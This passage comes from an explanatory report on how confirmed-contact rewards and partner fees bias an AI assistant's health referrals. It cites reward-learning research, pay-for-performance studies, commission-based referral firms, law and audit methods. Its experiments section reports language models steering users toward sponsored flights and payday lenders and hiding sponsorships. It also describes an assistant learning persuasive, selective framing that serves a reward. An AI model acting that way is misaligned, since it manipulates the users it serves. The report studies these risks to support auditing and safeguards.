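The numerator is the share of all referrals that end in an unreported contact, and the denominator is the share with no confirmation. In the four-destination example, the fraction of unconfirmed referrals that led to contact is 2% for the telehealth partner, 38% for the clinic, 35% for the peer group and 60% for the family. Scoring an unconfirmed referral as zero is therefore almost always right for the telehealth partner but usually wrong for the family.

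Reinforcement learning can formally distinguish unknown outcomes from failures. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the learner sees a reward after every action. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends a variant, the *monitored* Markov decision process, in which every action still earns a true reward but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the learner sees it. When the monitor hides a reward, the learner receives the symbol ⊥, meaning "unknown", instead of a number. For referrals, the monitor is the chain of booking systems, receptionists and consent forms. A reward for confirmed contact replaces every ⊥ with 0, which treats unknown outcomes as failures.

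In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested what that replacement does to a neural network. A simulated robot looked after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It could give up 0.2 per step to see its rewards. The best strategy is to do this until it has learned the job, then stop.

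A robot trained with ⊥ set to 0 kept turning on monitoring despite the penalty, presumably because its data showed no reward for unmonitored watering. An assistant has no monitoring button, but it can get the same result by recommending the partner.

Discarding the unknown cases didn't work either. The robot that learned only from visible rewards kept asking for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. Discarding unconfirmed referrals also distorts contact rates. If the clinic reports only arrivals, every outcome left in the data is a success, so its contact rate appears to be 100%. A partner that also reports missed appointments shows its true rate of 30%, and the family has no data at all.

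Collecting more confirmations of the same type won't separate s from q, because confirmations measure only their product, s × q. If 40% of users reach a clinic and it reports 10% of them, it produces the same number of confirmations as a clinic that 4% of users reach and that reports all of them. Estimating s and q separately requires information from outside the reporting system.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's third robot learned to predict rewards from the ones it had seen and used its predictions wherever the true reward was hidden. It soon stopped giving up reward for monitoring and came close to the best possible score. In another test, this type of robot watered plants properly on both sides of the room even though the monitor covered only the left half.

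Then the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one cost a point that the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. A model that predicts the value of peer groups from telehealth records could make the same mistake in either direction. (Estimating unreported contacts is a subject of its own.)

### Why caution can lead to the same place

A careful designer might have the learner assume the worst about anything it can't observe. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a choice of three moves. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the learner can never see which. After enough attempts, a cautious learner rules out the third move even if it leads to the treasure.

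This policy is defensible because it is what the researchers call minimax-optimal, meaning that it does best in the worst world consistent with what the learner can observe. Their algorithm also tries hard to observe every reward it can before assuming the worst about the rest, so a clinic that occasionally reports would get a fair number of trials. But if even one reward is never visible, no amount of experience guarantees that the learner will find the best policy.

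Family referrals are in that position, with q = 0. The lowest possible reward for a referral is also 0, so a worst-case learner would give family referrals the same score as the naive scheme does, although they have the second-highest average benefit in the example.

How much a learner loses by being cautious depends on what it treats as unfamiliar. In a later experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and chose policies that scored well under whichever of ten randomly picked models predicted the lowest reward. These robots watered unfamiliar plants up to four-fifths less but kept watering ordinary plants in the unmonitored half. By analogy, a cautious assistant might keep recommending a free clinic that resembles clinics with good records but stop recommending a Thursday library meeting that resembles nothing in its data.

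Assuming the best about hidden rewards fails in a different way. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The learner sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic learner expects both coins to be excellent, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. It never finds out what that coin is worth, so it keeps making the same choice. An assistant that made the same assumption could keep telling a man with psychosis to ring his brother, because it would never receive a report that lowered its estimate of that referral's value.

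### Paying for the one task that can be measured

Economists have studied this difficulty in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics thought a fixed salary would be better because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

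In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The employer benefits from all the tasks but sees only noisy measurements of some of them. It pays a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with those measurements. If the employer raises the rate for one task, the worker moves attention to it from the others. The best contract balances the extra output against the burden on the worker, including the income risk from noisy measurement.

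Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to bonuses. The case for rewarding any one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. The case for rewarding telehealth appointments therefore depends on how well the developer can observe clinic visits and calls to relatives, as well as on how accurate the booking records are.

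In training, a large β works like weak incentive pay. A reward that is the same for every destination works like a fixed wage, and in the formula it leaves the referral shares unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers can use restrictions instead of incentives when performance is hard to measure. For an assistant, that might mean a cap on the partner's share of referrals.

The comparison is imperfect because an assistant doesn't get tired and has no income to worry about. Its lack of risk aversion matters little, since Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't require risk aversion. The competition between tasks carries over unchanged, because referral shares must add up to 100%. A more serious difference is that a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about curiosity, while an assistant starts with the habits its earlier training gave it. If those were poor,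 a flat reward would preserve them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the problem of specifying rewards for AI as closely related to the economic one and cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper. The closest formal counterpart is the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), where a person cares about L features of the world but the robot's reward depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can't increase every feature at once.

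They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles down, every feature missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded feature, so it can't yet have reached its best score. In the referral formula, every destination except the one with the highest s × q likewise loses its entire share as β approaches zero.

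Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the person ends up worse off without limit. One is that the neglected features can fall far enough to outweigh any gain. This condition doesn't hold in the four-destination example because a share can't go below zero. The worst outcome there is that everyone goes to the partner, for an average benefit of 0.150. The condition could come closer to holding if a bad referral harmed the person, which a benefit scale from 0 to 1 can't represent.

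Their example is a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system further reduces diversity and well-being. A developer who tested such a system early would see an improvement. The referral example has no early improvement, because the partner is the worst choice for those users from the start.

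Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave unchanged every feature its reward omits, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. For referrals, this would mean freezing the share sent to each destination that doesn't report and training the assistant only on choices among those that do. The second is for people to revise the reward at regular intervals as neglected features become scarcer. Both require someone to know which features the reward omits.

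### Paid and unpaid care in British general practice

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has tried something similar with doctors. In April 2004 it began paying family doctors' practices according to more than 150 indicators of quality, such as whether they had recorded a diabetic patient's blood pressure. The scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, provided 20–25% of practices' income but paid nothing for much of their work.

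Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues compared the two groups of activities in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011). Unpaid care kept improving at its previous rate in the first year, but by 2006–7 it was significantly below the level that the earlier trend predicted. Quality had still risen substantially for all the indicators since 2001, so unpaid care had improved more slowly than expected but had not got worse. Doran and colleagues concluded that the gains from payment seemed to have come with a small negative effect on care outside the scheme.

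Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, compare these results with those of other studies. For the 19 unpaid indicators, the median difference from trend was 0.0 percentage points after one year and −1.9 after three, with the middle half of indicators between −5.5 and 0.1. Most of the shortfall came from simple checks, such as taking a measurement, which were 4.3 points below trend. Unpaid treatments were only 0.2 points below.

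Paid indicators were 6.1 points above trend after one year (83 indicators) but only 0.7 above it after three (72 indicators). That fading makes the results less clear. British care was already improving quickly before 2004, and some of the shortfall in unpaid care may reflect a general slowdown that would have happened anyway. But among simple checks, paid ones were still 0.6 points above trend after three years, while unpaid ones were 4.3 below. That gap is harder to explain without some shift of attention.

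The scheme also scored unknown outcomes as failures, so if a practice didn't record whether a patient's blood pressure was under control, the rules assumed that it wasn't. A practice could therefore improve its score by recording results it had previously left out, with no change in anyone's health. Ho and colleagues warn that changes in recording may explain some of the apparent gains in outcomes, and some of the losses after the NHS withdrew payments. Similarly, the number of confirmed contacts may rise only because the assistant now favours places that keep records.

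The British results support the predicted direction of the bias, but they're a poor guide to its size. Doctors have professional standards, and a patient with an unpaid problem can insist on discussing it in person. Practices could also use the extra income to hire staff, so they could do more paid work without doing less unpaid work. An assistant's referral shares always add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. Training also adjusts an assistant's behaviour over thousands of scored conversations instead of through an annual payment. These differences suggest a larger shift than 1.9 points, though no study of doctors can show how much larger.

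One finding counts in favour of the reward. Some of the studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed found halo effects, in which paying for an activity such as smoking advice in one group of patients also improved it in groups the payment didn't cover. An assistant that learns to explain a first telehealth appointment well might also get better at preparing people for a free clinic, which would raise contact rates everywhere.

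The formula leaves this effect out because it holds s fixed, but it can show how large the effect would need to be to return average benefit to its starting level. In the four-destination example, contact rates would have to rise by about 40% at every destination. Part of that rise is needed only because a higher contact rate at the partner also increases the reward for referring people there, which raises the partner's share of referrals from 83% to 93%.

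## Checking who gains when a partner pays for referrals

In the four-destination example, the partner service got most of the referrals because it reported its contacts, even though it paid the developer nothing. If the partner also pays for each booking, the developer has a second reason to send people there. The two problems need separate checks, because cancelling the fee would not remove the reporting bias, and better reporting from free clinics would not remove the developer's reason to favour whoever pays.

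### How a fee can reach the model

The average reward, s × q, does not include prices, so two telehealth companies with the same contact and confirmation rates earn the same reward even if one pays the developer $40 per appointment and the other pays nothing. A fee changes the assistant's behaviour only if someone at the developer lets it.

Fees influence referrals most directly when the reward includes revenue. Suppose each confirmed appointment earns 1 point plus 0.005 points for every dollar of the fee. With s at 0.30 and q at 0.95, referrals to a company that pays $40 earn an average reward of 0.342, compared with 0.285 for one that pays nothing. If the two companies start with equal odds and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the paying company by exp(0.57), or 1.77. It then receives 64% of the referrals that go to either company.

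Partner fees can also influence referrals in ways that are harder to spot. The developer can tell the assistant to mention partners in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Managers can compare several trained versions of the assistant and release the one that earns the most. A developer with few engineers will also probably build data links first for the companies that pay. The fee then determines which destinations have a high q, even though it isn't part of the reward.

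| Destination | Reports contacts? | Pays the developer? | Why the assistant might favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital whose records users can import | Yes | No | Its contacts earn reward |
| Therapy directory with a flat listing fee | No | Yes | The developer may promote it in the system prompt |
| Partner telehealth company | Yes | Yes | Both reasons apply |
| Free clinic | No | No | Neither reason applies |

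An assistant can also favour a company that has never paid or reported anything. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that 41 language models recommend, warns that a model can become an "unwitting sales representative" for one manufacturer, whatever the cause. Before signing a contract with any company, a developer should therefore record how often the assistant already recommends each one. Without that baseline, nobody can tell later whether the contract changed its recommendations.

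### One message for the invoice and the training data

Suppose the woman without insurance keeps her telehealth appointment. The developer can use the same confirmation message to reward the conversation and to add $20 to the telehealth company's monthly invoice. This costs little and helps catch errors, since a company that pays for every record will complain about wrong ones.

When an assistant is rewarded only for confirmed referrals, the partner's billing rules affect what it learns. A therapy company's contract may pay only for new patients. If the best advice for a user is to go back to a therapist she saw last year, her return generates no fee, so the company sends no confirmation and the assistant gets no reward. And if the company disputes a charge and the developer cancels it to keep a good customer, a real appointment is recorded as a failure in the training data.

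Using confirmations for both billing and training also gives the partner opposite reasons to misreport. A company that pays for each confirmation can save money by reporting fewer. But if confirmations train the assistant, reporting more will bring the company more referrals. The size of the fee determines which reason is stronger.

In an invented example, two telehealth companies split 10,000 referrals evenly. At each company, 45% of referred users book and 30% attend, and 95% of the companies' messages reach the developer. Company A reports only the visits that patients attend, so its average reward is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. Company B reports every booking, so its average reward is 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43. With β at 0.1, training raises company B's share of referrals from 50% to 81%.

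| | Both companies report visits | Company B reports bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to company B | 5,000 | 8,061 |
| Patients who attend company B | 1,500 | 2,418 |
| Confirmations from company B | 1,425 | 3,446 |
| Confirmations from both companies | 2,850 | 3,999 |
| Patients who attend either company | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If company B makes $100 on each visit before paying the developer, its 918 extra visits are worth about $92,000. At a fee of $20 per confirmation, its 2,021 extra confirmations cost about $40,000, so over-reporting is profitable. Company B breaks even at a fee of about $45 and does better by reporting honestly if the fee is higher. Under a flat monthly fee, extra confirmations cost nothing, so company B has the strongest reason to over-report. But a flat fee is also the obvious way to stop the developer from profiting on each additional booking.

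The developer has little reason to investigate, because at $20 per confirmation its income rises from $57,000 to about $80,000, even though the two companies together see the same number of patients as before. Company A will notice that it has lost more than half of its referrals, and the easiest way to win them back is to start counting bookings too.

### A Place for Mom

Human referral services have long worked on commission. A Place for Mom, an American company founded in 2000, helps families find assisted living for an older relative. The service is free to families, and the facility pays the company when the relative moves in.

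In a letter to the company's chief executive, Casey (2024), who then chaired the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging, disputed its claim to be unbiased. The company listed about 14,000 of the country's roughly 30,600 facilities, and told families only about those it had a contract with. Casey also pointed to a press investigation, which found that within the previous two years inspectors had cited some winners of the company's "Best of Senior Living" award for neglect or substandard care.

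The fee was the first month's rent and care, so a more expensive facility paid more. According to the company's own figures, which Casey quoted, 38% of families who moved a relative into assisted living exceeded the top of their budget, by an average of $987 a month. For memory care, 55% did. These figures are consistent with the service steering people towards expensive facilities, but they don't prove it. Families may understate what they can afford, as one of the company's employees had suggested in a blog post, and some areas may have nothing suitable at the price families first name.

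The company also told facilities that its advisers did their best not to send them any "federally funded family". Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, covers some daily services for almost one in five assisted living residents across 46 states. For an AI developer, this screening may be the most important detail in the letter, because families on Medicaid would hardly appear in the company's records of successful moves, and an assistant trained on those records would have very little information about where they do well.

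McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported on the letter alongside an earlier statement in which A Place for Mom said it was dedicated to giving families transparent information. Margaret Cabell, the company's chief community relations officer, later gave a fuller defence in FOX6 News' *Wisconsin bill seeks 'transparency' from senior care referral companies*. She said the company explains on its website, on the phone and in a follow-up letter how it earns its money. She also said it refers families only to licensed facilities and that its online database includes some that don't pay it. Casey's narrower complaint was that families couldn't see what each facility paid the company. The company could truthfully say that it discloses its business model even if families don't know which recommendation earns it the most.

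Brenda Brito, who appears in the same FOX6 News report, wanted a home for her mother within five minutes' drive, but she got many calls from places much further away. She noticed Summit Woods, a facility near her son's school, and asked for a referral. She didn't get one, as Summit Woods wasn't on the limited list of facilities that had contracts with A Place for Mom. She contacted the facility herself, and her mother now lives there. Brito found this better option because she happened to drive past it. Someone who asks an assistant about depression is much less likely to come across a peer group by chance.

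Commissions don't always lead to this result. Lauren O'Desky, who works for a rival agency, Oasis Senior Advisors, told FOX6 News that her business regularly places people in facilities that pay it nothing. She opposed a Wisconsin bill that would make agencies disclose their financial ties and fees, predicting it would create more paperwork and confusion. The bill was still in committee at the time. The state's assisted living association, which supports it, said eight other states had similar laws.

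A Georgia bill would stop agencies from collecting a referral fee after 24 months, according to GASLA's *New Levels of Transparency in the Senior Living Referral System in Georgia*, an article from the facilities' trade association. The association says 90% of placements happen within 12 months, citing A Place for Mom's own research. A time limit also matters when training an AI assistant. If a company can claim any customer who spoke to the assistant in the past two years, it will claim many whom the assistant did nothing to persuade, and the training system will reward conversations that had no effect.

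A lawsuit against another referral site, Caring.com, concerned people looking for one particular home. Tushnet (2025), in *Landing page that misdirected searchers away from real senior living community*, explains that people who clicked "Request Tour" on a page about a Georgia facility reached a Caring.com representative, who directed them to a facility in the site's network. Caring.com argued that it openly disclosed its commissions and had never promised unbiased advice. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding only that the claims were plausible. Caulder (2026), in *Senior Home, Care Referral Site Drop False Ad Suit Dispute*, reported in July that the two sides in what appears to be the same case had agreed to end it, so a court may never rule on whether the site broke the law.

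### R360 and the promise of a personal match

R360, a Florida company, advertised a national network of addiction specialists on television. In May 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, took action against the company and its owner, Steven Doumar. According to the complaint, R360 told callers that it would connect them with a treatment centre that met their individual needs, and that an expert had rigorously evaluated the centres. Its system instead routed each caller automatically to a member of the network. Doumar, who had no relevant training or experience, chose the members after a cursory review.

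When the FTC announced the case, it called the centres R360's clients but didn't say what they paid or whether they paid per call, so the case is better evidence about false claims of matching than about the effects of a particular fee. It was the agency's first case under a 2018 law against fraud in addiction treatment, which also covers services that only make referrals.

R360 would have scored very well under a confirmed-contact reward. With automatic routing, nearly every caller reaches a destination and the network can record it, so s and q would both be close to 1 even if nobody tried to match callers to suitable care.

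The settlement bars R360 and Doumar from making such claims again and includes a $3.8 million civil penalty, which the court order suspends because they couldn't pay it. A developer choosing partners therefore has reason to check a centre's quality beforehand instead of relying on the threat of a fine to keep it honest.

### What to check in a contract

Casey asked A Place for Mom for a sample contract, its fees by state and its procedure for checking safety records. Most of those requests apply just as well to an AI developer's agreements. The table below combines them with the billing problems described above.

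| Part of the agreement | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Event that triggers the fee | Whether the partner pays for a click, a booking, a first visit or a completed course of treatment |
| Amount | Whether the fee rises with the price of the service, the user's insurance or the number of referrals |
| Patients who don't count | Whether the contract leaves out returning patients, people on public insurance or people who can't pay |
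| Time limit | How long after a conversation the partner can attribute a visit to it |
| Volume | Whether the developer has promised a minimum number of referrals or agreed not to list competitors |
| Use of the data | Whether the developer may train on confirmations, and whether patients have agreed to that |
| Corrections | Who can change or cancel a record, and whether the change reaches the training data |
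| Audit | Whether the developer can compare a sample of confirmations with the partner's appointment records |
| Safety | Who checks licences, inspections and complaints, how often, and whether anyone warns users already referred |
| Ownership | Whether the developer, its directors or its investors own part of the partner |
| Ending the agreement | Whether the developer can leave without a penalty if referrals turn out to harm users |

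Agreements that guarantee a partner a minimum number of referrals deserve particular suspicion. A developer that has promised 5,000 referrals a month has to deliver them regardless of how well the partner suits the people who ask for help that month.

Casey also requested lists of the 100 facilities that brought the company the most revenue and the 100 to which it referred the most people. Overlap between the lists would be hard to interpret, because a facility that receives more referrals will usually bring in more revenue even if the adviser is honest. It would be better to compare referrals with the fee per patient. Among services with similar prices, waiting times and locations, those that pay more per patient shouldn't receive more referrals.

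### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Several experiments from 2026 measured how sponsorship affects language models. All of them put the commercial influence in the model's instructions or in other text the model read, and none trained a model on referrals. Their percentages therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a confirmed-contact reward.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models, acting as travel assistants, to prioritize certain airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend to a customer either a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the differences among those tested suggest that a developer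 would have to test its own model.

When a customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored one. On average, the models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

Wu and colleagues also examined whether the size of the commission mattered. They described each model's choices with the equation

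log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a − b × (extra price / user's wealth) + g × commission

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The number a measures the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, b measures its sensitivity to the burden on the user, and g measures its sensitivity to the company's income in dollars. In most models, a was high and b was positive, while g was small or inconsistent. Some models already recommended the sponsor nearly every time, which left little room for a bigger commission to have an effect.

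*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The openly available models chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%, although these rates depend a good deal on which model grades the replies. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

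So these models responded to being asked to favour a sponsor, but hardly at all to how much the sponsor paid. Training would probably be different because, if the reward includes revenue, the amount matters directly, as it did for the company that paid $40 and received 64% of shared referrals.

The most worrying results concern payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high cost. Wu and colleagues told models to promote such lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, the two OpenAI models named or described a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. Their keyword search could also count warnings against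 the loans, but after checking 30 replies they judged that this inflated the figure by less than 2%.

Maier and colleagues found a simple defence for flight buyers. When the user first asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% among the openly available models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate only from 45% to 26%. The table worked because the model already had the details of both flights and could choose between them on price. When someone asks where to get help for depression, the assistant has no list of options to work from. If training has taught it to leave out free clinics, its table may leave them out too.

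Unlike these studies, which measured what models recommend, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people then choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

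| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Promoted books correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

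Putting sponsored books first made little difference in either format, and the large effect came from the chatbot's arguments. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding warnings to the other books and describing those books flatly. In a referral, an assistant using these tactics might mention the clinic's waiting list but not the telehealth company's price. Everything it said about both could be accurate, and a user would have trouble noticing the omission.

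An assistant rewarded for confirmed contacts might learn these tactics without being told to persuade. Persuasive wording leads more users to contact the partner, which increases the reward, while equally persuasive wording about the clinic adds almost nothing to it. Salvi and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants were choosing a book worth a few dollars. People may be more careful about medical care, or less careful if they are desperate.

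A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, tested a situation closer to health referrals. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by doctors, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. Nobody told the models to promote anything, but they chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement, compared with 35.0% without it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from zero to 100%.

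The advertisements often shifted recommendations between drugs that were all medically appropriate, and didn't clearly increase recommendations of inferior drugs or unsupported supplements. This makes the effect less dangerous but harder to detect, because a doctor reviewing a single answer would find nothing wrong with it. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of written answers. According to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026), answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

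Referral decisions resemble these cases because the telehealth company, the clinic and the peer group may all be reasonable suggestions. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that in an earlier version of the research, Google's models shifted the most, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's changed comparatively little. The study didn't examine whether any patient's prescription or health changed as a result.

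### Referral fees in American law

The main federal law is the Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value for referring patients for care that a federal programme such as Medicare or Medicaid covers. It also covers payment for recommending such care, so an AI developer could be liable even if it employs no doctors. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

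This law may explain why A Place for Mom avoids families on Medicaid. A commission for placing them could be a kickback under the federal statute, while a commission for placing a family that pays privately usually isn't. A developer's lawyers might likewise advise limiting paid referrals to users without public insurance. The assistant would then receive confirmations mostly from people who can pay, so a law meant to protect public programmes could leave the people who rely on them underrepresented in the training data.

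Federal regulations describe some arrangements that don't violate the statute, including one for referral services. To qualify, a service must accept every provider that meets its requirements and charge them all equally. The fee must be based only on the cost of running the service, not on the number or value of federally funded referrals. The service must also tell each person how it chooses its providers, whether they pay a fee and how it selected the one it is recommending. An arrangement that doesn't meet these conditions may still be legal, depending on its details.

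Addiction treatment has a stricter law, the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act of 2018. It covers recovery homes, addiction treatment facilities and laboratories, and applies to private insurance as well as public programmes. A fee for each patient admitted to an addiction centre would therefore be risky even if every patient had private insurance. One of the law's exceptions covers payments to employees and contractors, but only if the payments don't vary with the number of people referred.

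Fees for online bookings have fared better. In a 2019 advisory opinion, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services considered an online directory that planned to charge health professionals for bookings by new patients. The office concluded that the fees could amount to illegal payments but said it would not seek penalties, partly because the directory would set its fees in advance at market value and would not vary them based on whether a federal programme covered the patient.

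A developer can't rely on that opinion, because it protects only the company that requested it. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a directory lists doctors who match a search, while someone may describe their symptoms to an assistant for twenty minutes before it names one company. That is closer to advice from a trusted professional, which regulators have long treated as a more serious risk than ordinary advertising.

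Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots (House Bill 452) prohibits suppliers from using such a chatbot to advertise a specific product or service in a conversation unless the chatbot clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or agreement behind it. Suppliers also may not use what people type to decide which advertisements to show them. Chatbots may still recommend that someone see a licensed professional. A recommendation that earns a referral fee is harder to classify, because it looks like permitted advice to the user but is paid for like an advertisement. The law may not cover general assistants, since it applies only to chatbots that offer something resembling therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can do so.

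### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It promised that the ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not show them near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Anthropic announced in February that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers wouldn't influence its responses.

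Both promises rule out letting a company buy a better answer, but they don't clearly cover a reward that favours whoever reports back. A developer could train the assistant on confirmed appointments without considering fees, and truthfully say that no advertiser had influenced it, even if it sent most people to the developer's partners.

When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale and said that this didn't affect which products the assistant showed. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking could depend partly on whether they had enabled the in-chat checkout. The stated reason was a better experience for the user, which is plausible, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient. Still, this factor could only help merchants that had enabled the checkout and therefore paid the fee.

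### The case for charging partners

Referral fees pay for a service that many people couldn't otherwise get. A family in a crisis can phone A Place for Mom for free. According to the company's *FAQ* for facilities, its contact centre calls back within a minute of receiving an online form, which few public agencies could match. Providers also benefit. Pacific Coast Business Times (2024) reported that home care organisations on California's Central Coast recruited clients through the platform and valued its reach and ease of use.

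In his letter, Casey replied to the first point by arguing that the service isn't really free because facilities pass the commission on to residents. Residents probably do bear some of it, but how much depends on the local market. A facility with empty rooms may absorb the commission itself. Even a family that pays indirectly may be better off than one that has to search alone.

Fees could also cover an AI developer's cost of finding out what happened to users. Engineers have to build and maintain a data link, and referral platforms like the one in Trenton are expensive to run. If telehealth companies don't contribute, the developer may decide not to track outcomes at all, and an assistant that nobody checks could be giving worse advice than a biased one.

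This is a good argument for charging partners a fee, but not for basing the fee on the number of bookings, because a data link costs about the same to run whether it carries a hundred records or a thousand.

### Whether disclosure or separation is enough

Disclosure alone does little to protect users. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which suggests that a developer shouldn't let the model write its own disclosure. A fixed notice outside the conversation would be harder for the model to reframe. The notice would still be worth having even if a distressed person ignores it, because journalists and regulators can use it.

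A disclosure also doesn't change the reward, so training would favour the partner as much as before unless the notice made people less likely to contact it.

A stronger measure is to separate recommendations from commercial aims, which Salvi and colleagues suggest regulators could require of companies. Shryock reports that the Mount Sinai researchers want developers to keep promotional material away from clinical advice. For referrals, the accounts department would receive billing records, and the training system would receive a separate message that uses its own definition of a contact and leaves out fees. An appointment with a returning patient would count in training even though it earned no money. The people who decide which version of the assistant to release wouldn't see revenue by partner.

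This separation removes most of the ways a fee can influence the model, but it leaves the bias in reporting. Partners would still gain from over-reporting, and if the developer stopped charging per confirmation, a false one would cost them nothing. Separation therefore has to come with audits of the partner's appointment records. Even then, the company's executives will know where its income comes from when they decide which partner's data link to build next.

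The federal conditions for referral services suggest a way to limit that last problem. A developer could open its data link to any service that meets published standards, charge every commercial service the same fee to cover costs, and waive the fee for free clinics, so that payment no longer determines who can report. Partners' fees could also help clinics with the work of reporting, but at Trenton's price of about $1,500 per referral, it would take 75 fees of $20 to pay for one record from a small charity. The clinics would need something much cheaper, such as a reply to a text message. Opening the link wouldn't help the woman's sister or the Thursday group, since neither is likely to connect to it even for free.

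## Testing a trained assistant for the bias

The referral formula gives only a rough forecast. A developer can measure the actual effect of referral training by saving the assistant just before it and again afterwards, giving both versions the same cases, and comparing the share of referrals each destination receives.

*Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit of 41 language models, is a useful template. The researchers wrote 19 short cases, worded each as a clinician, a caregiver and a patient might, and followed each version with five different questions. They sent these 285 prompts to every model three times, which produced 35,055 responses. They didn't test any model before and after a round of training, so a developer has to add that comparison.

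### Writing matched cases

The developer can start with the case of the woman without insurance and vary whether she has insurance, whether she can pay, how soon she needs help and whether she has a relative she trusts. Two settings for each fact give 16 versions of an otherwise identical message.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used a similar method for emergency care, adding one phrase at a time to a baseline case. The models had instructions to ignore facts such as insurance and housing, so any change in their answers was a mistake. A referral assistant, however, often should change its answer. For example, it should be more likely to suggest a free clinic to someone who has lost insurance. The developer needs to know whether training made the assistant less responsive to such facts.

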